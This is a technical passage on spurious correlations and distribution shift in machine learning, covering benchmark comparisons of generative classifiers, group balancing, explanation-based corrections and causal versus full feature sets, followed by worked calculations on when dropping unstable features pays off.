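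Li and colleagues also tested whether learning to model text was enough by itself. They trained language models of the same size and design in three ways. Training them to predict only the label gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, and training them to predict the text and then the label gave 35.4%. Training them to predict the text from the label gave 61.4%, so the improvement came from modelling the text separately for each label.

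The next table compares generative classifiers with other methods that use no group labels, even for tuning. The first three columns show worst-group accuracy. Camelyon17 tests how well a model finds cancer in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, and FMoW tests how well it classifies satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
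|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% | 78.3% | 27.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 65.8% | 31.8% |
| Balancing the labels only | 31.6% | 68.9% | 58.1% | 78.3% | 26.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier scored highest on all five datasets, although its lead over label balancing on CelebA was negligible. Part of its large lead on Waterbirds came from a component, trained on other data, that compresses the images before they reach the diffusion model. With a simpler component fitted only to Waterbirds, the score fell to 61.7%, still almost twice the score from ordinary training. The same replacement raised the score on Camelyon17 to 93.8%.

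The method was also less accurate than ordinary training on ordinary test data from CivilComments (79.8% compared with 90.6%). Choosing between two labels for one image takes 200 runs of a large network, and Li and colleagues call the computation needed to use these classifiers "impractically high" at present.

A generative classifier can also rely on a spurious feature if the core feature is too noisy. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights independent features by their mean divided by their variance, as in the earlier worked example. Li and colleagues studied a core feature equal to the label plus noise with standard deviation 0.15, and a spurious feature equal to B times the label in 90% of examples and −B times the label in the rest. With unlimited data, the core feature contributes an average of 1/0.15² ≈ 44 to the score for the correct label. The spurious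 feature contributes 2.2 when its sign matches the label and −2.2 when it doesn't. Neither value depends on B, so making the spurious feature larger does not increase the classifier's reliance on it, unlike in Puli and colleagues' max-margin example.

If the noise in the core feature rises to 0.6, the feature contributes only 2.8. The classifier is then right in about 63% of cases where the spurious feature is wrong, compared with almost 100% before. In Li and colleagues' simulations with this much noise, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both on ordinary data and on the minority group. On Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, a generative classifier would probably rely on colour too.

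### How tuning changes the rankings

Just Train Twice scored 81.1% on the worst group in CelebA when researchers tuned it with group labels, far above ordinary training. When Li and colleagues tuned it without group labels, it scored 42.1%, below ordinary training. They also used networks without pretraining, but ordinary training scored about the same on CelebA in both comparisons, so the lack of group labels is the more likely cause of the drop. On Waterbirds, ordinary training fell from 74.9% to 32.2%, so the lack of pretraining probably explains much of the difference there.

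Without group labels, developers usually tune for average accuracy, which can favour reliance on the spurious feature. They can also balance only the classes, not the groups within them. On Waterbirds, the background still matches most birds of each kind after class balancing. On CelebA, class balancing gives more weight to all blond people, including the rare blond men, which may be why it helped there.

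### When minority examples are very rare

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested methods on much smaller minority groups. Eight of its nine image datasets had 800 training images, with only 8 in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with only 2 in each. The researchers started from networks that already relied on a misleading cue and tried to correct them with Group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions:

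- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in a network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it from every image's representation.
- **RR-ClArC** trains the network further, with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- **CFKD** makes small edits to images that change the network's answer. A teacher then labels the edited images, and those whose true label has not changed become new training examples.

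The table shows the average results over the nine datasets, with true group labels for the methods that need them.

| Method | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had an advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. CFKD could therefore use information that the other methods could not get from 8 examples. One of the study's two authors had also helped develop CFKD, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

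Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend fitting the new layer to images the network has not seen, but here it was fitted to training images, usually 32 of them. The network had already memorised most of these, so there was almost no error left to correct. On the ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, 93 images per group were available, and last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

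The rankings also changed when the researchers had to infer the group labels by clustering attribution maps. The clustering gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. With true labels on the follicle images, last-layer retraining was the best of the four methods that need group labels, and P-ClArC was the worst. With inferred labels, P-ClArC was the best, and RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network.

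Tuning is unreliable with so few minority examples. With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of scoring 100%, so a developer who tries dozens of settings will probably find some that look perfect by luck. This especially affects P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to tune.

### Is plain balancing good enough?

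Developers have little reason to use more elaborate methods if balancing the groups works nearly as well. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested whether it does on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. In 95% of the training images, the label matched a cue, which was the digit's thickness, the patient's sex or an artificial image filter.

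One study compared balancing with feature disentanglement, which divides a network's internal features into one part for the label and one for the cue, and penalises statistical dependence between the two parts. Distance correlation and mutual information are two measures of this dependence. The table shows AUROC, in percent, on test images in which the correlation between label and cue was reversed.

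| Method | Digits | Fluid around the lungs | Deposits in the eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Balancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |

On the digits and chest X-rays, balancing alone came within about a point of the best result. On the eye scans, adding distance correlation raised the score by 8 points and made it much more consistent across training runs. On the X-rays, this combination took 3 minutes to train, compared with 2 for balancing alone and 52 for mutual information.

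Balancing left more information about the cue in the network than adding distance correlation did. In the chest X-ray test, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex with 67% accuracy from the part of the features meant for the label after balancing, compared with 54% after adding distance correlation. Reliance could therefore return if someone later retrained the last layer on unbalanced data. Ye and colleagues cite similar evidence that traces of a spurious feature can remain in a network after it has learned the core features.

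How much any of these methods helps depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the label. On the digits, none did much better than ordinary training until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of the training images. At 98%, the best methods raised AUROC by 25 to 30 points. A developer who knows the groups and has a moderate correlation can therefore reasonably start with balancing, though even this may make little difference.

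### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Balancing the data for one cue can make a model rely more on another. Suppose a core feature is right 80% of the time, cue A 90% and cue B 85%, and their mistakes are independent. No feature outweighs the other two together, so the best predictor follows the majority of the three. If developers balance the data so that cue A carries no information, the best predictor follows cue B alone, because cue B is right more often than the core feature. Among examples where the core feature is right and cue B is wrong, accuracy falls from 90% to zero.

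In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested trained networks on images with several misleading cues, such as a car's background and a nearby object. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another. Müller and Berens raise the same concern about their own benchmark, in which they controlled only one cue. Medical images can contain several redundant cues, as DeGrave and colleagues found in COVID-19 X-rays.

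Developers may not know that a second cue exists. The reproducibility study clustered attribution maps to find people's gender in CelebA, but the clusters often followed background colour instead. In Camelyon17, the clusters picked out a black bar that covered part of a few images and, by chance, appeared with only one label.

Balancing for both cues at once would avoid the problem, but it requires examples in which both cues are wrong. If each cue is independently wrong in 5% of a dataset the size of Waterbirds, both are wrong in only about 12 of the 4,795 images.

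## Is it better to drop unstable features or to keep them?

An unstable feature, whose link with the label varies between settings, can still improve predictions in settings where enough of that link remains. The methods in the previous section discourage a predictor from using such a feature, which helps if the link reverses but can discard useful information if it only weakens. A mathematical proof about the worst case supports dropping unstable features, but on real tabular data, predictors that used every available feature almost always did best.

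### The worst-case argument for causal features

The proof concerns features that cause the label. Smoking raises the risk of diabetes, possibly by the same amount in two regions even if many more people smoke in one. A prescription for a diabetes drug is an effect of the disease, but it also depends on doctors' habits, so its link with diabetes can change even if the disease does not.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, summarise the result. A domain is a setting such as a region, a hospital or a group of people. Let the label be Y = f_θ*(X) + ε, where f_θ* uses only the direct causes of Y and ε is random noise. Then

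θ* = argmin_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))].

Here ℓ is the loss, E_Q is the average over a distribution Q, and 𝒬 contains every distribution that someone could produce by setting the variables other than Y to any values. The supremum (sup) is the worst average loss that a predictor can suffer across those distributions, and the causal predictor has the lowest worst case. The result rests on these assumptions, where PA(Y) stands for the direct causes of Y:

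- The features include every direct cause of the label: PA(Y) ⊆ X.
- The causes produce the label in the same way everywhere: P_test(Y | PA(Y)) = P_train(Y | PA(Y)).
- The new domain differs from the training domain only through interventions on variables other than the label, with no limit on their size: P_test ∈ 𝒬.

A small example shows how much depends on the lack of a limit. Suppose X₁ causes the label and X₂ is an effect of it, with Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + η + δ. The noise terms ε and η are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift δ is zero in training but may take another value in use. A predictor of the form X₁ + w(X₂ − X₁) has a mean squared error of

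(1 − w)² + w² + w²δ².

In training, the best weight on X₂ is w = 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor (w = 0). If X₂ then shifts by δ, the error with w = 0.5 becomes 0.5 + δ²/4, which exceeds 1 once δ is larger than about 1.4. If δ can be any size, every predictor that uses X₂ has an unlimited worst-case error, so only w = 0 is safe. But if δ can't exceed some limit D in either direction, the best worst-case choice is w = 1/(2 + D²). This weight shrinks as D grows but never reaches zero, so dropping X₂ is too cautious for any finite limit.

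This kind of shift changes X₂ but leaves it informative about Y. If a fault such as a stuck sensor instead fixes X₂ at a value unrelated to Y, w = 0 is the best choice among these predictors, even if the fixed value looks ordinary.

### Causal features on 16 real tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features do better under the changes that occur in real data, using 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to sort the features by their relationship to the label. The table shows the grouping for predicting whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, where the domains are racial groups.

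| Relationship to diabetes | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, sex, marital status, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes |
| Arguably causal | 13 more | Body mass index, diet, exercise, income |
| Anti-causal (effects of diabetes) | 6 | High blood pressure, past stroke, health insurance |
| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey |

The arguably causal group can include features that both affect the target and are affected by it. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but treating diabetes with insulin can cause weight gain.

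The researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and tuned them only on data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the full feature set had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new domains, within the margin of error. Adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones also helped. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with the full set than with the causal set when the models moved to a new domain. The causal set had a smaller drop only when predicting hospital deaths, where its model gave every patient the more common label.

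Five tasks also had anti-causal features, which are effects of the label. Adding these to the causal features raised accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. However, a model that used only the anti-causal features did no better in the training domain than one that always gave the same answer, and in two of the five tasks it did extremely badly in the new domain.

These results don't contradict the proof, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge, because the tasks probably violate its assumptions. The strict causal sets almost certainly leave out real causes. In two hospital tasks, the strict set contains only 5 of 7,491 features, so it would be surprising if it predicted as well as the full set. The broader causal set is a fairer comparison, and its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the full set's in 15 of the 16 tasks. The full set therefore does better mostly because it starts out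 more accurate, not because it is more stable.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether errors in their grouping of features could explain the results. They drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions came from predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. There, it helped to remove the skill being tested, such as rounding, even though that skill is clearly a cause of the answer. Causes can also have different effects in different places. They mention that smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

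The full set of features may succeed because the domains contain similar people in different proportions. If people with the same recorded features have the same chance of diabetes in every domain, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others. Restricting the predictor to causal features then only discards information.

Nastl and Hardt also trained models on 1,000 examples of artificial data, then shifted the label, its causes, its effects or hidden common causes by 0 to 10 units. Models given all the features did best unless only the label's effects shifted and the shift was strong, in which case models given only the causal features did better. This matches the calculation above, where only X₂ shifts and the causal predictor does better once δ exceeds 1.4.

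### Accuracy on the line

Other studies compare many models instead of different feature sets. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* found that, on 15 tasks, accuracy in new domains rose roughly in a straight line with accuracy in the training domains. If models often gained accuracy from features that caused errors in new domains, the models with the best scores in training domains should have done relatively badly elsewhere. Methods designed for robustness reduced the drop in accuracy between domains, but they also lowered accuracy in the training domains.

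Nastl and Hardt took 14 of their 16 tasks from TableShift, so this is not independent support for their findings. The size of the drop was also strongly related to changes in label frequency. Such changes do not make any feature spurious, so TableShift may contain few of the shifts that would favour dropping features.

The pattern also appears in images. Miller and colleagues named it in *Accuracy on the Line*, where they found strong correlations on variants of two standard photograph collections, satellite images, wildlife pictures and an artificial task. Formally, a set of models has this property if there are constants a and ε such that, for every model,

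|Φ⁻¹(accuracy in training domains) − a·Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new domains)| ≤ ε,

where ε is small and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used earlier. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A positive a means that better models in the training domains are also better elsewhere. All of them can still lose a great deal of accuracy, so the line helps a developer choose between models but doesn't show that the chosen one is safe.

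In industry, data most often shift because time passes. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) collected eight industrial datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults and delivery times, and tested models on examples recorded after the training data. XGBoost's average lead over a basic neural network was 2.02% with random splits but 0.91% with splits by time. TabR, which looks up similar training examples, went from 0.60% better than the basic network to 2.78% worse, mainly because of one weather dataset. A random split can therefore mislead developers about which model will do best, even when the data change gradually.

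Rubachev and colleagues also reduced each dataset, which had between 103 and 986 features, to its 20 most important ones. The basic network did 5.65% worse on average, so the many minor features were useful together. This is only indirect evidence for keeping unstable features, because the researchers removed the least important features, not the least stable ones.

### Do these benchmarks contain misleading features?

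A test can't show the benefit of dropping a feature if the feature stays useful throughout the test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular benchmarks have this problem. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line, the strong correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they examined still showed this correlation. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, that the non-causal correlations must reverse in the new domain or their signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

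The earlier example of one strong and sixteen weak features can show what "weak enough" means. Suppose the strong feature is unstable, the weak ones are stable, and the strong feature's average value for each label shrinks to r times its training value while its noise stays the same. Here r = 1 means an intact link, 0 a vanished link and −1 a reversed one. A predictor with the best training weights then has an accuracy of Φ((4 + 4r)/√8), and one that drops the strong feature has an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%. Dropping it is better when r is below 0.41. More generally, dropping is better in this model when

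r < (√(1 + t) − 1)/t,

where t is the unstable feature's squared signal-to-noise ratio in training divided by that of the stable features combined. The right-hand side is always below one half. A link can therefore lose half its strength before dropping the feature is worthwhile, but it doesn't have to reverse.

If r is zero or negative, putting more weight on the strong feature (up to its training optimum) raises accuracy in the training domain and lowers it in the new one, so the line slopes downwards. Colored MNIST has such a reversal, but even there the result depends on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a training domain in which colour correlated with the label in the same direction as in the hardest test domain, after which the worst score was much closer to the typical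 one.

Similar reversals occur in real data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) attributes them to spurious features and argues that they become more likely as the shift grows. When researchers collect a new version of the same test set, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together, but under an extreme shift, most features that were useful in training may be misleading. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

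A benchmark average can also hide large subsets of examples on which models with higher accuracy in the training domains do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. They used these records to search for such subsets, then confirmed the pattern on models they had not used in the search. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy in the training domains and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the subset was not just a collection of hard cases.

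This finding weakens the argument that unstable features are harmless when the two scores fall on a straight line, but it doesn't show that dropping those features would raise average accuracy. A correlation measures how consistently two scores move together, not how much accuracy the better models lose. The researchers also chose the images by their effect on the correlation, whereas a hospital would see other patients too. The largest subset in which the correlation clearly reversed ranged from 6% of the test images in a collection of drawings and photographs to 77% of the chest X-rays.

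Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods should provide real benchmarks on which those methods succeed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Both requests are reasonable, but benchmarks selected because accuracy on the training distribution does not predict accuracy on a new one can only show which methods cope with a misleading feature. To learn how often features become misleading, researchers would need a sample of deployments chosen without regard to whether this had happened.

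*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that removing unstable features works best when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does in Colored MNIST, and less well when many subtle properties change. It also found that more training data can partly replace removal. In one version of the task, a network trained on 500 grey images beat one trained normally on coloured images by 13 points, but with 2,000 images the lead was only 3 points.

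### When dropping a feature is worthwhile

The proof and the tests on tables fit the same rule. Let G be the accuracy a predictor gains by using the feature when its link is intact, and L the accuracy it loses by using the feature when the link fails, both compared with a predictor that drops it. If the link fails in a fraction q of cases, dropping the feature gives higher average accuracy when

q > G/(G + L).

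The table applies this to the example with sixteen stable weak features and to a version with only four.

| | Sixteen weak features | Four weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the strong feature | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy with it, link intact | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy with it, link gone | 92.1% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy with it, link reversed | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| Drop it if the link vanishes in more than | 27% of cases | 46% of cases |
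| Drop it if the link reverses in more than | 4% of cases | 16% of cases |

With sixteen weak features, the threshold for a reversed link is close to the earlier 3% break-even point between the best training weights and equal weights. With only four, the weak features are poor substitutes for the strong one, so keeping the strong feature is better unless failures are fairly common. This may be why the strict causal sets did so badly in Nastl and Hardt's tests, where many useful features had no substitute among the recorded causes.

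The rule uses average accuracy, which is appropriate if failures are scattered among many cases. If the link between a feature and the label fails for everyone at one hospital, the predictor can do badly for that hospital's patients despite a good average over all hospitals. A developer who must protect every site should instead compare accuracy at the worst sites, which makes the decision closer to the one considered in the proof. In that case, the causes of the label are a good choice of features only if they predict it well enough to be useful.

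Developers rarely know q, but they can sometimes judge it from how a feature arises. Chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, so a detector meant for untreated cases should not rely on them. In the diabetes task, high blood pressure is also an effect of the condition, but part of the link is biological and may persist across groups.

### Between dropping and keeping

A developer can also give an unstable feature part of its usual weight. In the example with sixteen weak features, when r is 0.41, accuracy is 97.7% whether the developer drops the strong feature or keeps its full weight, but keeping 41% of the weight raises accuracy to 98.5%.

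Anchor regression, a method for linear models by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, chooses the weight from differences between known domains. The developer picks a variable that marks those differences, such as the hospital, as the anchor A. With R as the prediction error, the method minimises

E[(R − E[R | A])²] + γ·E[(E[R | A])²].

The first term measures how errors vary within each hospital, and the second measures each hospital's average error. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ gives more weight to keeping the average error close to zero at every hospital.

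In the example with one cause and one effect, suppose that δ was +1 at one training hospital and −1 at another, with equal numbers of patients. The formula becomes (1 − w)² + w² + γw², so the best weight on the effect is w = 1/(2 + γ). This weight gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts of up to √γ. It is 1/3 when γ = 1. When γ = 8, it falls to 1/10 and protects against shifts nearly three times as large as those in training. As γ grows, the weight approaches zero and the predictor approaches the causal one. The developer still has to guess how large future shifts will be, and the method does not protect against kinds of shift that were absent from the training data.

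Combining two models is another compromise. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combines a standard model with a robust one that ignores the spurious features, after adjusting each so that its confidence matches its accuracy. In the paper's simplified analysis, the combination is more accurate than either model if the spurious features are missing or weaker in the new domain. If the features' link to the label reverses, the combination's accuracy falls between the two, so the robust model alone would be better.

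Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) keep the unstable features but relearn how they relate to the label in the new domain. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, needs no labels from that domain because it uses predictions from the stable features instead. In Colored MNIST, shape predicts the recorded label correctly 75% of the time. If colour matches the label in a share r of the new images, and shape and colour make mistakes independently, colour agrees with the shape-based prediction in 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r of them. An observed agreement of 30% therefore implies that r is 0.1, so the predictor should treat each colour as evidence for the opposite label. The method reached 88.1% accuracy on the test images, 13 points more than shape alone can.

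The calculation fails if shape and colour tend to make the same mistakes, or if shape's accuracy has also changed. It also needs stable features that predict better than chance. If shape were right only half the time, colour would agree with it in half the images whatever r was, so the developer would learn nothing about the link.
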